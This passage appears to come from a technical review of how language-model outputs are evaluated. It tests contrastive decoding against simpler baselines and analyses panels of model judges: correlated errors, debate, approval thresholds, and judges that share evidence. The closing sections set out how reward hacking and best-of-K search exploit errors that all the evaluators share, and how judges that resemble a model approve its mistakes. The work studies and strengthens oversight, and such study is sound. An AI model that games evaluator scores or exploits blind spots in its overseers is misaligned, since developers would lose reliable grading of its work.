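| Sampling with the mask | 85.4 | 78.6 | 76.3 |
| Sampling with the mask and VCD | 86.6 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| Greedy decoding | 89.4 | 84.0 | 80.9 |

In Yin and colleagues' tests on three models and three sets of questions, the mask alone raised scores by 1.4 points on average and VCD raised them by 2.0, so the mask explains about 70% of VCD's gain. VCD scored slightly higher than the mask alone in all nine comparisons. Their conclusion that the mask accounts for nearly all of the gain from contrastive decoding is stronger than these results support.

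The mask also doesn't turn sampling into greedy decoding, although they suggest it does. On the random objects, adding the mask to sampling closes only 1.6 points of the 5.6-point gap between sampling and greedy decoding. If a model is split 70 to 30 between "yes" and "no", both answers pass the mask, so sampling can still pick either one.

The practical conclusion still holds. Greedy decoding beat VCD by at least 1.9 points in all six comparisons on the two LLaVA models, and it needs one run of the model per token instead of two. On tests other than POPE, adding VCD to greedy decoding worsened results. For instance, the share of captions that mentioned an absent object rose from 21.6% to 25.4%.

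### Whether the shift depends on the error

A push towards "yes" could still be useful if it were much weaker when the object is absent. Bendre, Gupta and colleagues tested this in July 2026 in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* by measuring the push on each question. They gave LLaVA-1.5-7B 9,000 POPE questions and looked at its "yes" answers, of which about 260 were false and 3,453 were true.

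For each "yes" answer, they computed how much subtraction at λ = 1 changed the log-odds of "yes", and they summarised the result as an AUC. The AUC is the chance that subtraction pushes a randomly chosen false "yes" further from "yes" than a randomly chosen true one. A value of 1 would mean perfect separation, and 0.5 is chance.

| Amateur | AUC | Average shift, false "yes" | Average shift, true "yes" | False "yes" answers pushed further towards "yes" |
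|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted image (VCD) | 0.523 | +3.32 | +3.60 | 96.5% |
| Misleading instruction (ICD) | 0.639 | −0.17 | −0.06 | 25.7% |
| Altered features (SID) | 0.691 | +1.61 | +3.11 | 79.7% |

For VCD, the 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.55, so the shift is no better than chance at telling false answers from true ones. ICD does better and pushes in the right direction, but its shifts are very small. LLaVA's "yes" answers had median log-odds of 3.16, so a shift of −0.17 rarely changes one. SID's shifts are the most informative because they push true answers towards "yes" much harder than false ones, but they also push most false answers towards "yes".

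A result near chance could also mean the test was too weak to detect a real effect. To rule this out, Bendre and colleagues built an artificial shift that depends on whether the object seems to be present, using a classifier trained on the model's internal activity. It reached an AUC of 0.89. They then mixed small amounts of the artificial shift into VCD's shift and found that the test could detect a useful component 24 times smaller than VCD's average shift.

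The contrast may preserve so little information because subtracting one model from the other largely cancels what they share. A similar classifier trained on the amateur's internal activity could still tell present objects from absent ones, with AUCs of 0.78 for VCD, 0.80 for SID and 0.94 for ICD.

Next, they replaced the subtraction with a constant added to the log-odds of "yes" on every question. Greedy decoding scored 85.5%, VCD and ICD 85.0%, and SID 85.9%. The best constant, +0.84, scored 86.9%. Using VCD's average shift as the constant scored 86.5%, which is higher than VCD itself, so varying the shift between questions made VCD worse. It also made SID worse, but not ICD.

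This comparison is a little unfair to the contrastive methods. Bendre and colleagues tuned the constant on the 9,000 test questions but didn't tune a constant for any of the contrasts. SID in particular might do better if we added a negative constant to cancel its overall push towards "yes". A fair test would tune a constant for each method on questions outside the test set.

### Captions and random noise

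Bendre and colleagues then had three models describe 500 photographs. The table shows the percentage of captions that mention an object not in the photograph. Both contrastive methods sampled text using a mask with α = 0.1.

| Method | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| SID | 51.8 | 29.6 | 33.2 |
| Mask alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
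| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding was best on every model. On the two newer models, the mask alone did clearly better than either contrast that used the same mask, so the subtraction undid most of the mask's benefit.

Another test on LLaVA replaced the contrast's adjustments with random numbers that had the same average and spread. The noise matched to VCD gave 51.4%, compared with 57.2% for VCD itself, and the noise matched to SID gave 51.5%, compared with 51.8% for SID. Random numbers contain no information about the picture, so these results give no sign that the adjustments did. But the noise was also about two points better than the mask alone, which it shouldn't be, so differences of that size between methods are probably chance.

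Their last piece of evidence is weaker. They report that the contrast raised the logits of absent objects more often than it lowered them. But the tokens' probabilities depend only on the differences between their logits. They also counted words that the model had written, and a word is more likely to appear if the contrast raised its logit.

Counting over the ten leading candidates at each step avoids the second problem. By this count, SID on LLaVA raised 58.7% of the real objects and 38.8% of the absent ones. It favored real objects somewhat, but not enough to beat greedy decoding.

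### Methods that do repair errors

Chen and colleagues, who published CONCOR in November 2026, come closest to defending contrastive methods. They accept the criticism of POPE and of caption scores, but they found that some of these methods do correct errors. Their test uses five-object questions, on which a general push towards "yes" can't help, and compares the logits before the mask removes anything. Contrasting with the distorted image failed this test too, but AvisC, which alters the image features differently from SID, almost always favoured the right object.

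AvisC also did well on POPE, raising the share of present objects that LLaVA reported from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowering the share of absent ones from 8.1% to 7.0%. A constant that produces more "yes" answers for present objects can't produce fewer for absent ones. SID was less selective, raising both shares, to 78.3% and 8.9%, yet its overall accuracy was slightly higher than AvisC's, at 84.7% against 84.5%.

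Neither Yin and colleagues nor Bendre and colleagues tested AvisC. Their results are strong evidence against VCD, but they don't show that subtraction can never help. Chen and colleagues sampled their answers, so a sharper distribution may explain part of AvisC's gain in accuracy on the five-object questions, though it can't explain the direction in which the logits changed.

They also found a problem with judging these methods by captions. Adding descriptive words but no new objects to the start of a caption raised the share of continuations that mentioned an absent object from 20.0% to 31.7%. All five contrastive methods they checked made captions more descriptive. A method could therefore choose better between objects at each step and still produce worse captions, because its more descriptive style leads to more mistakes later.

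### Evidence from audio models

In *How Contrastive Decoding Enhances Large Audio Language Models*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) used greedy decoding throughout, so neither sampling nor the mask can explain their gains. They tested four kinds of amateur on three models that answer questions about recordings. The two best amateurs were the same model without the recording and the same model with a noisy one.

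The benefit varied widely between models. On SAKURA, which tests recognition of animals, emotions, languages and speakers' gender, removing the recording from the amateur's input raised Qwen2.5-Omni's score from 69.6% to 82.7%, but DeSTA2.5-Audio's only from 75.0% to 76.1%. Audio Flamingo 3's score fell from 75.0% to 73.9% on the harder MMAU test.

To find out why, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers into four types. Six people labelled 300 answers as a check, and on Qwen's answers GPT-4o agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. The table shows how often contrastive decoding corrected each type of error for Qwen, averaged over the two best amateurs.

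| Error without the contrast | Corrected |
|---|---|
| Falsely says there is no recording | 41.2% |
| Guesses openly or declines to answer | 34.2% |
| Gives faulty reasoning | 22.8% |
| Asserts a wrong answer without reasons | 19.1% |

The first two types made up 66% of Qwen's errors, but 80.5% of DeSTA's errors were faulty reasoning and 99.5% of Audio Flamingo's were bare assertions, which explains why those two models gained so little.

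Subtraction corrected about a fifth of the confident errors, but some of those corrections may be luck. Most questions are multiple choice, and with four options, switching at random from a wrong answer to another option gives the right answer a third of the time. Lin and colleagues didn't compare the contrast with random noise, which would have shown how many corrections to expect by chance.

The first word of the answer explains much of the pattern. Without the recording, the amateur's likely openings include "Hmm" and "Sorry", so subtraction makes the expert less likely to start that way. Subtraction corrected 56.0% of the false claims that there was no recording when the first token changed, compared with 10.5% when the token stayed the same. For faulty reasoning, the correction rates were 23.6% and 22.6%, so a different opening made little difference.

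These results fit the condition that contrast helps when the amateur is more prone to the error than the expert. Without the recording, the amateur is even more likely than the expert to answer that it can't hear anything. With a distorted image, the amateur misses objects instead of inventing them, which is the opposite of the error VCD was meant to remove.

But the corrections don't prove that a second run of the model is needed. The amateur model favors openings like "Hmm" and "Sorry" to much the same degree on every question, so a fixed penalty on those words at the start of an answer might fix many of the same errors. A prompt stating that a recording is attached might too. The fixed penalty is the audio version of the constant that did so well on POPE, and it would be very easy to try.

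### A protocol

The prompt, the maximum length and the rule for reading answers should be fixed before any comparison. *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) reports that changing which tokens count as "yes" or "no" moved LLaVA-1.5-7B's score on POPE's hardest questions by 6.13 points, more than the gain reported on those questions by five of six papers on reducing hallucination. λ, α and any other constants should be chosen on questions that are not in the final test.

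Then compare the full method with each of the following:

1. Greedy decoding from the expert alone. If the task has a right answer, this shows whether the contrast does more than avoid unlucky samples. For stories and other open-ended text, greedy decoding repeats itself too much to be a serious rival, so compare with a good single-model method such as contrastive search.
2. The mask alone, with λ = 0 and everything else unchanged. Any remaining gain comes from subtraction. When sampling, try several temperatures as well, because subtraction can also sharpen the distribution.
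3. A constant shift. For questions with fixed options, add one number to each option's logit, the same on every question. For free text, penalise a few common openings. If this does as well, the amateur adds nothing specific to the question. Allow the contrast its own constant too, so that the comparison is fair.
4. Random noise of equal size. Draw a separate number for every token, and repeat the test several times. This shows how much of the gain would come from any disturbance. A stricter version uses the contrast's real adjustments but takes them from a different question.
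5. A count of the answers that the contrast repairs and the answers that it breaks. Use greedy decoding for this, because sampled answers also change by chance.

Some developers have started to respond to the criticism. *Dismantling Pathological Shortcuts* (2026) reports that its method of reducing errors about images still helps under greedy decoding. This rules out sampling as the explanation, but the improvement could still come from a constant shift.

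A gain from the mask or a constant is still useful to someone who only wants a better system, but the tests matter because the simpler method needs only one model. They also show whether the gain is likely to carry over to other questions. A constant that helps on questions where the model says "no" too often will hurt where it says "yes" too often, as VCD did on the harder POPE questions.

### Repaired and broken answers

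In an invented test of 1,000 questions, contrastive decoding raises accuracy from 60% to 64%.

| | Right with contrast | Wrong with contrast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without contrast | 520 | 80 | 600 |
| Wrong without contrast | 120 | 280 | 400 |
| Total | 640 | 360 | 1,000 |

The contrast repairs 120 answers but breaks 80, so the system loses more than an eighth of the answers it originally got right. A method that repaired 45 and broke 5 would have the same 64% accuracy but be much safer to deploy. Real methods also differ in this way. In the CONCOR test, SID and AvisC raised LLaVA's accuracy by similar amounts, but SID broke more than five times as many correct answers.

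We can also use the two counts to check whether the gain could be due to chance. If the contrast had no real effect, repairs and breaks would be equally likely, and the difference between them would rarely exceed twice the square root of their sum. Here that limit is 2 × √200 ≈ 28, and the difference is 40, so the gain is probably real. Lin and colleagues used McNemar's test, which works on the same principle.

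The counts help to predict what happens on easier or harder questions as well. Suppose a contrast repairs a share r of the wrong answers and breaks a share b of the right ones. It raises accuracy only if the expert's accuracy without it is below

r / (r + b)

In the example, r is 30% and b is 13.3%, which gives a limit of 69%. If r and b stayed the same on an easier test of 1,000 questions where the expert scored 90%, the contrast would correct 30 wrong answers but make 120 right answers wrong, and accuracy would fall to 81%.

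In Lin and colleagues' averages for Audio Flamingo 3, the contrast repaired about 17.6% of wrong answers and broke about 6.2% of right ones, which puts the limit at roughly 74% accuracy. The model scored 75.0% on MMAU without the contrast, and both of the best amateurs lowered that score. On MMAR, where the model scored 60.8% without the contrast, the formula predicts a gain of about three points, but one amateur raised the score by only 0.2 points and the other lowered it by 0.8. The shares evidently differ between tests, so they need to be measured on the kind of question the system will be asked.

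## Using a panel of models as judges

Developers often have language models grade other models' work because human graders are slow and expensive. But a single judge may favour the answer it reads first, the longer answer, or answers that resemble its own. With a panel, several models judge the same work and vote, in the hope that their biases cancel out.

### The Condorcet jury theorem

The mathematical case for panels goes back to a theorem about juries that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The theorem applies when an odd number of voters answer a yes-or-no question, each voter has the same probability of being right, that probability is above one half, and the voters' errors are independent given the truth. Under these conditions, the majority's accuracy rises with every pair of added voters and approaches 100%. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78%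 of the time with 3 voters, 90% with 9, and 98% with 25.

The reason is that, as with coin tosses, the share of right votes settles close to p over many independent votes, and p is more than half.

The theorem fails without independence. Nine copies of a judge that is right 70% of the time are still right 70% of the time. For cases in between, the effective number of votes gives a rough guide. If nine judges' errors have an average correlation of 0.39, they are worth

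9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 votes

As the number of judges grows, the formula approaches 1/0.39, so a panel with a correlation of 0.39 can't be worth more than about 2.6 independent votes, and five judges are already worth almost 2.

### Nine judges, two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation of 0.39 on a panel of nine judges from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. The judges labelled 1,000 items from each of four datasets. In the main one, MNLI, they decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. SNLI has the same task with different sentences, and in AlphaNLI the judges chose which of two explanations fits a story better. A hundred people had labelled each item in these three datasets, and Kohli took their most common answer as correct. In the fourth dataset,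 RewardBench, the judges chose the better of two responses to a request.

Kohli estimated what independent judges would have achieved by simulating judges with the same error rates and typical confusions as the real ones, but with independent errors at each of three difficulty levels.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| Majority of nine judges | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
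| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

The panel performed about as well as its best member on MNLI and worse than it on the other three datasets. All nine judges were wrong on the same 51 MNLI items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would have been expected.

Agreement among the judges was also weaker evidence than it seemed. They were unanimous on 319 of the MNLI items and right on 90.9% of those, whereas independent judges would have been right on about 99.98% of their unanimous verdicts. Unanimity was still informative, because the majority was right only 63.1% of the time when at least one judge dissented.

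Some of the shared error probably comes from items whose correct answer is disputable. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, and 36 of the 51 items that every judge got wrong came from the third on which people disagreed most. But ambiguity can't explain all of the shared error, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 independent votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

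The best single judge is also a hard baseline to beat, because Kohli picked it using the same labels used to score it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge on SNLI, but it scored 68.3% on MNLI, almost four points below the panel. Someone who chose a judge on one task and used it on the other would have done better with the panel.

### Attempts to repair the vote

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature left the panel at about 2.2 effective votes. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

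Choosing judges from different developers helped little. Judges' errors correlated at about 0.44 within the same family and 0.39 across families. The highest correlation was between Claude and Gemini, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of votes fell to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same hard items. Dropping any one of six judges raised the panel's accuracy.

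Kohli then tried three ways of weighting the votes. The first was the Dawid–Skene method, which Rozza and colleagues also used. The second weighted judges by their accuracy on labelled items, and the third chose weights using the correlations between the judges' errors.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene, no labels | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
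| Weights from accuracy | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Weights from correlations | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

The first two methods closed at most 11% of the gap between majority voting and the simulated independent judges. The third helped on three datasets but lost 2.5 points on AlphaNLI. Kohli concludes that the problem lies in the judges, not the voting rule.

That claim is too strong, because giving one judge all the weight is also a weighting rule, and on SNLI it would have closed almost half of the gap. On MNLI, weights proportional to accuracy could hardly have changed the result, because the judges' accuracies ranged only from 64% to 72% and their votes would have counted almost equally.

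People's errors seem to overlap less than models' do. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the three datasets with human labels, which implies correlations between 0.08 and 0.16. But Kohli drew the labels at random from each item's pool of 100, so the estimate leaves out habits that one person carries from item to item. The correct answers also came from this pool, which favours the human panel.

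### Where panels do better

Pat Verga and colleagues made an influential case for panels in *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024), where panels of smaller, varied models outperformed a single large judge across six datasets. Kohli attributes the difference between their conclusion and his own to the baseline, since Verga and colleagues compared panels with the average judge. The nine judges in Kohli's study averaged 67.5% on MNLI, and the panel gained 4.5 points compared with that average.

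A panel can also beat its best member. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used judges to check labels for 12,726 product descriptions. The judges decided whether a text supports a claim such as "colour: silver", contradicts it or leaves it open. Seven models with three prompts each gave 21 configurations. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. The majority vote scored 95.2%, compared with 92.1% for the best single configuration and 88.0% for the average one.

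Using different models helped more than using different prompts. Three judges from three families averaged 91.8%, while one model with three prompts averaged 89.9%. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families, a much larger difference than Kohli found.

The scoring favours the panel, however. A program had generated each description with an intended label. When the panel's majority matched that label, which happened for 88.9% of products, Scarinci and colleagues accepted it as correct without a human check. An expert's audit of 400 such cases suggests that about 2.4% of the accepted labels are wrong, or 2.1% of the whole set. On these products, the scoring marks the panel as correct and any judge that gave the right answer as wrong. If the best judge was right on half of them and repeated the panel's mistake on the rest, the panel's true lead would be about 1 point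 instead of 3.

Two other studies found very small gains over the best single judge. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested models of up to 14 billion parameters as judges. Each judge saw a reference answer and had to say whether a solution was correct. The five best judges were combined into all ten possible panels of three. The best panel was 0.06 points more accurate than the best judge, and the other nine were no more accurate than that judge.

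In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three models use news sources to decide whether 1,189 events had happened. Correlations between the models' errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. A majority vote was half a percentage point more accurate than the best model, and weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence raised the lead to 1 point, or 12 events.

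| | Judges | Effective votes | Average judge | Best judge | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, MNLI | 9 | 2.2 | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Scarinci and colleagues | 21 | 2.6 | 88.0% | 92.1% | 95.2% |
| Kota | 3 | 1.4 | 82.0% | 82.4% | 82.9% |
| Laddha and colleagues, best panel | 3 | not reported | 89.3% | 89.55% | 89.61% |

All four panels beat their average member. Whether a panel beats its best member depends partly on how far that member is ahead of the others. Kota's models were within about a point of one another, so giving them equal votes could do little harm, but on SNLI weaker judges often outvoted a much better one.

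But the judges in Scarinci and colleagues' study also varied widely, from 76% to 92%, and their panel still beat its best judge. The effective number of votes doesn't explain the difference either, since it was almost as low as in Kohli's study. Only a test on labelled examples can show whether a given panel beats its best judge.

### Letting the judges debate

A panel can also discuss an item before it votes. In Kota's version, each model first answered alone, then read the other two models' anonymized answers and reasoning, and answered again. Accuracy fell to 76.1%, lower than any of the models achieved alone. Compared with independent voting, the debate made about 120 correct answers wrong and corrected 37 wrong ones.

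Laddha and colleagues found smaller losses. Their judges criticised one another's verdicts for up to five rounds, and every debate ended less accurate than its strongest judge alone. The shortfall was 0.8 points for three copies of Qwen3-4B and 3.3 points for the best debate between different models.

Both studies suggest that a confident wrong verdict can persuade a judge that was right. A bare verdict of "correct" or "incorrect" also gives the other judges little to examine. Debate may help more when judges have to assess an essay or weigh complex evidence, tasks that Laddha and colleagues did not test.

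### Judges that resemble the model they judge

A judge can share errors with the model whose work it grades, as well as with the other judges. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity for this purpose. Simple agreement won't do, because two accurate models agree often just by being right. They therefore subtract the agreement that independent models would reach:

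similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option if each draws its answer from its own probabilities. Chance agreement is calculated as if each model gave the right answer its actual average probability and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. Suppose two models each give the right answer 80% probability on four-option questions. Chance agreement is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3 ≈ 0.65. If their observed agreement is 0.75, their similarity is about 0.28. Zero means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. Tempting wrong options can inflate this score, just as they can inflate the agreement that Kim and colleagues measured.

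Nine judges then marked other models' free-text answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without seeing the correct answers. Each judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

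Better models are also more similar to good judges, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The correlation between a model's similarity to the judge and the marks it received was then between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. A judge without an answer key will accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself, so it can give similar models higher marks without recognizing their style.

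Keeping a model off the panel that grades it is therefore not enough, because the panel will still approve its wrong answer if most of the judges share the misconception behind it.

Differences between models can also be useful in training. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels produced by weaker ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets. The strong model improved more when its mistakes differed more from those of the weak one. They attribute this to complementary knowledge, since a weaker model can still contain knowledge that the stronger one lacks.

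Such differences may become harder to find. Goel and colleagues report that models' mistakes grow more similar as the models become more capable, consistent with the trend Kim and colleagues found. So replacing every judge with a stronger model can make each judge more accurate while reducing the benefit of using a panel over a single judge.

### How many approvals to require

When judges decide whether to accept a piece of work, a simple majority is only one possible rule. Requiring more approvals lets through less bad work but rejects more good work. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, compare thresholds by their loss:

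loss = share of good work rejected + c × share of bad work accepted

The weight c combines how common bad work is with how harmful each mistake is. If 10% of submissions are bad, and accepting a bad one is 20 times as harmful as rejecting a good one, then c = (0.1 × 20) / (0.9 × 1) ≈ 2.2. The higher c is, the more approvals the best rule requires.

Correlated errors weaken the protection of any threshold. Li and Hai model each verdict as depending on a hidden score, part of which all the judges share. If each judge is right with probability p above one half and the hidden scores have correlation ρ, then even an infinitely large majority has an error rate of

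Φ( −Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, the error rate is about 14%, compared with 20% for one judge. A correlation of 0.6 between hidden scores corresponds to about 0.37 between right-or-wrong marks at this accuracy, which is close to what Kohli and Scarinci and colleagues measured.

The correlation between judges can also differ between good and bad work. In a made-up example, half of all submissions are good, and each of nine judges independently approves a good one 75% of the time. One in 20 bad submissions contains a trap. Each judge approves a bad submission 95% of the time if it contains a trap and 20% of the time if it doesn't.

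| Approvals | Share of good submissions | Share of bad submissions | Chance that the submission is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 9 | 7.5% | 3.2% | 70% |
| 8 of 9 | 22.5% | 1.5% | 94% |
| 7 of 9 | 30.0% | 0.3% | 99% |
| 6 of 9 | 23.4% | 0.3% | 99% |
| 5 of 9 | 11.7% | 1.6% | 88% |

On a panel of nine judges, unanimous approval is weaker evidence that a submission is good than eight approvals, because good submissions usually get a dissenting vote or two, while those with a trap often get none. A rule that requires unanimity accepts 7.5% of good submissions, and 30% of what it accepts is bad. A rule that requires at least six approvals accepts 83% of good submissions, and 6% of what it accepts is bad.

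Li and Hai show that the same reversal can occur in their model when the judges' errors are more correlated on bad work than on good work. If the correlations are equal and the judges are equally reliable, more approvals are always stronger evidence that the work is good.

They found little sign that the reversal is common. They collected 174,384 verdicts from 28 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on facts, maths solutions, computer code and common misconceptions. For open models from different families, the hidden scores had an average correlation of 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones, although individual pairs varied. In Kohli's MNLI data, too, unanimous verdicts were more accurate (90.9%) than those with a single dissenter (78.7%).

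Li and Hai then chose thresholds on half of the items and tested them on the other half. A simple majority had an average loss of 60.3 (losses are multiplied by 100). Thresholds chosen to account for the loss from each kind of mistake, but assuming independent errors, lowered it to 52.5. Accounting for the measured correlations as well lowered it to 50.8. Most of the benefit therefore came from weighing the two kinds of mistake, which requires no model of correlation.

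Repeated verdicts from the same judge model at a temperature of 0.7 had a median correlation of 1.00, and taking the majority of three verdicts hardly reduced the loss.

### Judges that read the same evidence

Judges also fail together when they rely on the same faulty information. Suppose a panel must decide whether to delete a copy of a database, and a monitoring tool wrongly reports that nobody is using the copy. If every judge reads that report, their votes all depend on one source.

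In *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, He and Yu (2026) simulated panels of three reviewers in this situation. In the shared setting, all three read the faulty source. In the separate setting, one read the faulty source and the others read two sound ones. The table shows how often the panel approved an unsafe action.

| | Two approvals needed | Three approvals needed |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, shared source | 97.3% | 74.4% |
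| Different models, shared source | 96.8% | 72.7% |
| Same model, separate sources | 6.7% | 0.1% |
| Different models, separate sources | 6.7% | 0.1% |

He and Yu simulated the reviewers instead of using language models. They programmed each reviewer to fail with a set probability after reading the faulty source, so their finding that using different models hardly helps follows from their assumptions. Real models might differ in how often they notice that a report is out of date. He and Yu have published 120 test cases for measuring this, but no results from real models yet.

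The simulation is still useful for showing how shared sources affect a panel. When all seven reviewers read the same faulty source, the panel approved every unsafe action, so adding reviewers did not help. When the reviewers had separate sources, they disagreed in about 91% of cases, compared with 26% when they shared one, and the disagreement made the fault visible. However, sources that look separate can have a common origin. For example, two monitoring tools that query the same database provide only one piece of evidence.

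In Kota's experiment, all three models received the same search results. On 14% of the questions, both independent voting and debate gave the wrong answer. Kota did not test the models with separate searches, so it is unclear how many of these failures came from the evidence and how many from the models.

### Building a panel

1. Collect a few hundred items of the kind the panel will judge, with answers that people have checked without seeing the judges' verdicts. Kohli's estimates of the effective number of votes settled down at 200 to 300 items. Keep half of the items for the final test.
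2. Run every candidate on the first half and find the best single judge for this task. A ranking from another task may mislead. Phi-4, the most accurate judge of right and wrong answers in Laddha and colleagues' study, came ninth out of 16 at grading conversations.
3. Choose three to five judges of similar accuracy from different families, and check the correlations between their errors. Leave out close relatives of the model whose work they will judge.
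4. Give the judges separate evidence where possible, and trace each source back to its origin. If they must share a source, check that source directly.
5. Have each judge vote before it sees the others' verdicts.
6. Estimate the cost of each kind of mistake. For every possible threshold, count the good items rejected and the bad items accepted, and choose the threshold with the lowest loss.
7. Compare the panel with the best single judge on the second half. If the panel doesn't come out ahead, use the single judge.
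8. Measure how often unanimous verdicts are right, and use that figure as their reliability. In Kota's test, unanimous answers with high stated confidence were right 97.9% of the time and covered 47% of the questions. Continue to send a random sample of unanimous verdicts to a person, because no dissenting vote will point to the mistakes among them.

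## Optimising against a panel of evaluators

A panel can grade a fixed set of answers well and still fail once a developer uses its scores to choose answers or to train a model. Choosing by score favours answers that the panel overrates as well as good ones. Averaging the scores reduces the effect of one judge's error but not of an error that every judge makes, so a search for high scores tends to find the errors that the judges share.

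The simplest such search is best-of-K selection. A model writes K answers to the same prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, which developers train on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the answers don't improve.

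### What averaging removes

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much protection a panel gives against this. In the simplest version of their model, a judge's score for an answer has four parts:

score = quality + offset + shared error + individual error

The offset is how much the judge raises or lowers all its scores on that prompt. It is the same for every answer, so it can't change which answer scores highest. The shared error varies from answer to answer but is the same for all judges, for instance if they all overrate long answers. The individual error is specific to one judge.

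Averaging the scores of J judges leaves the shared error as it was and cancels part of the individual errors:

variance of the average error = shared variance + individual variance / J

Disagreement is the average squared gap between the judges' scores and their mean, the quantity that Krogh and Vedelsby called ambiguity. The shared error moves every score by the same amount, so it drops out of these gaps. If the judges are equally generous, then

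expected disagreement = individual variance × (J−1)/J

If five judges' errors have a shared variance of 0.2 and an individual variance of 0.8, each judge's error has a total variance of 1. The error of their average score has a variance of 0.2 + 0.8/5 = 0.36, the same as for 2.8 independent judges. Adding more judges cannot bring it below 0.2. The expected disagreement among the five is 0.64.

Swapping the two variances lowers disagreement to 0.16 but raises the variance of the average error to 0.84, so the panel that agrees more is less reliable.

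### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

Suppose five judges all give a long answer 8 and a short answer 6. We would see these scores if the long answer were two points better, but also if the answers were equally good and every judge added a point for length and took one off for brevity.

Afrin and Shihab's proof generalises this. For any quantity h that varies between answers and averages zero, adding h to each answer's quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged, because each score is the sum of quality and error. The disagreements between judges also stay the same, but the shared error changes by h. No calculation on the scores alone can therefore measure the shared error, however many judges or answers there are. Measuring it requires either outside information about quality or an assumption about what the shared error looks like.

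### How search enlarges the error

The overstatement of the chosen answer is its score minus its true quality. Let v be the variance of the average error. If large errors are about as rare as under a bell curve, the chance that one answer's error exceeds t is at most e^(−t²/2v). With K answers, the chance that any error exceeds t is at most K times that, which stays small only when t is well above √(2v log K). Afrin and Shihab prove that, leaving the offset aside,

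expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log K)

where log is the natural logarithm. The table applies this to the example.

| Judges | v | Limit at K = 4 | Limit at K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.67 | 3.72 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 1.00 | 2.23 |
| Unlimited | 0.20 | 0.74 | 1.66 |

Increasing the number of answers from 4 to 1,000 multiplies the limit by 2.2. A panel of unlimited size choosing among 1,000 answers has about the same limit as a single judge choosing among 4, so searching over more answers can cancel the entire benefit of adding judges.

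These figures are upper limits. In Afrin and Shihab's simulations with bell-shaped errors, the average overstatement never exceeded 56% of the limit. If quality in the example also follows a bell curve, with a variance of 1, the five judges overstate the quality of their chosen answer by about 0.32 at K = 4 and 1.00 at K = 1,000. The answer's true quality also rises, from 0.88 to 2.78 above average. So an inflated score doesn't prove that search has made the answers worse.

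### One outside check or two

The shared error can be measured by comparing the panel with an outside check, such as a stronger judge that took no part in the selection, but the check's own error distorts the estimate. Subtracting the check's score from each judge's score puts the check's error into every difference, where it looks exactly like an error that the judges share. If the check's error has a variance of 0.5, the estimate for the five judges is 0.36 + 0.5 = 0.86. The disagreement between judges doesn't change, so the mistake can't be detected from the data.

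A second check solves this if its errors are unrelated to those of the first check and of the judges. Compute the panel's apparent error against each check, multiply the two, and average over many answers:

average of (panel error − first check's error) × (panel error − second check's error) = v

The products of unrelated errors average to zero, so only the panel's own variance remains. In a simulation where this variance, v, was 0.625, using one check with an error variance of 1 gave an estimate of 1.63, while using two such checks gave 0.62.

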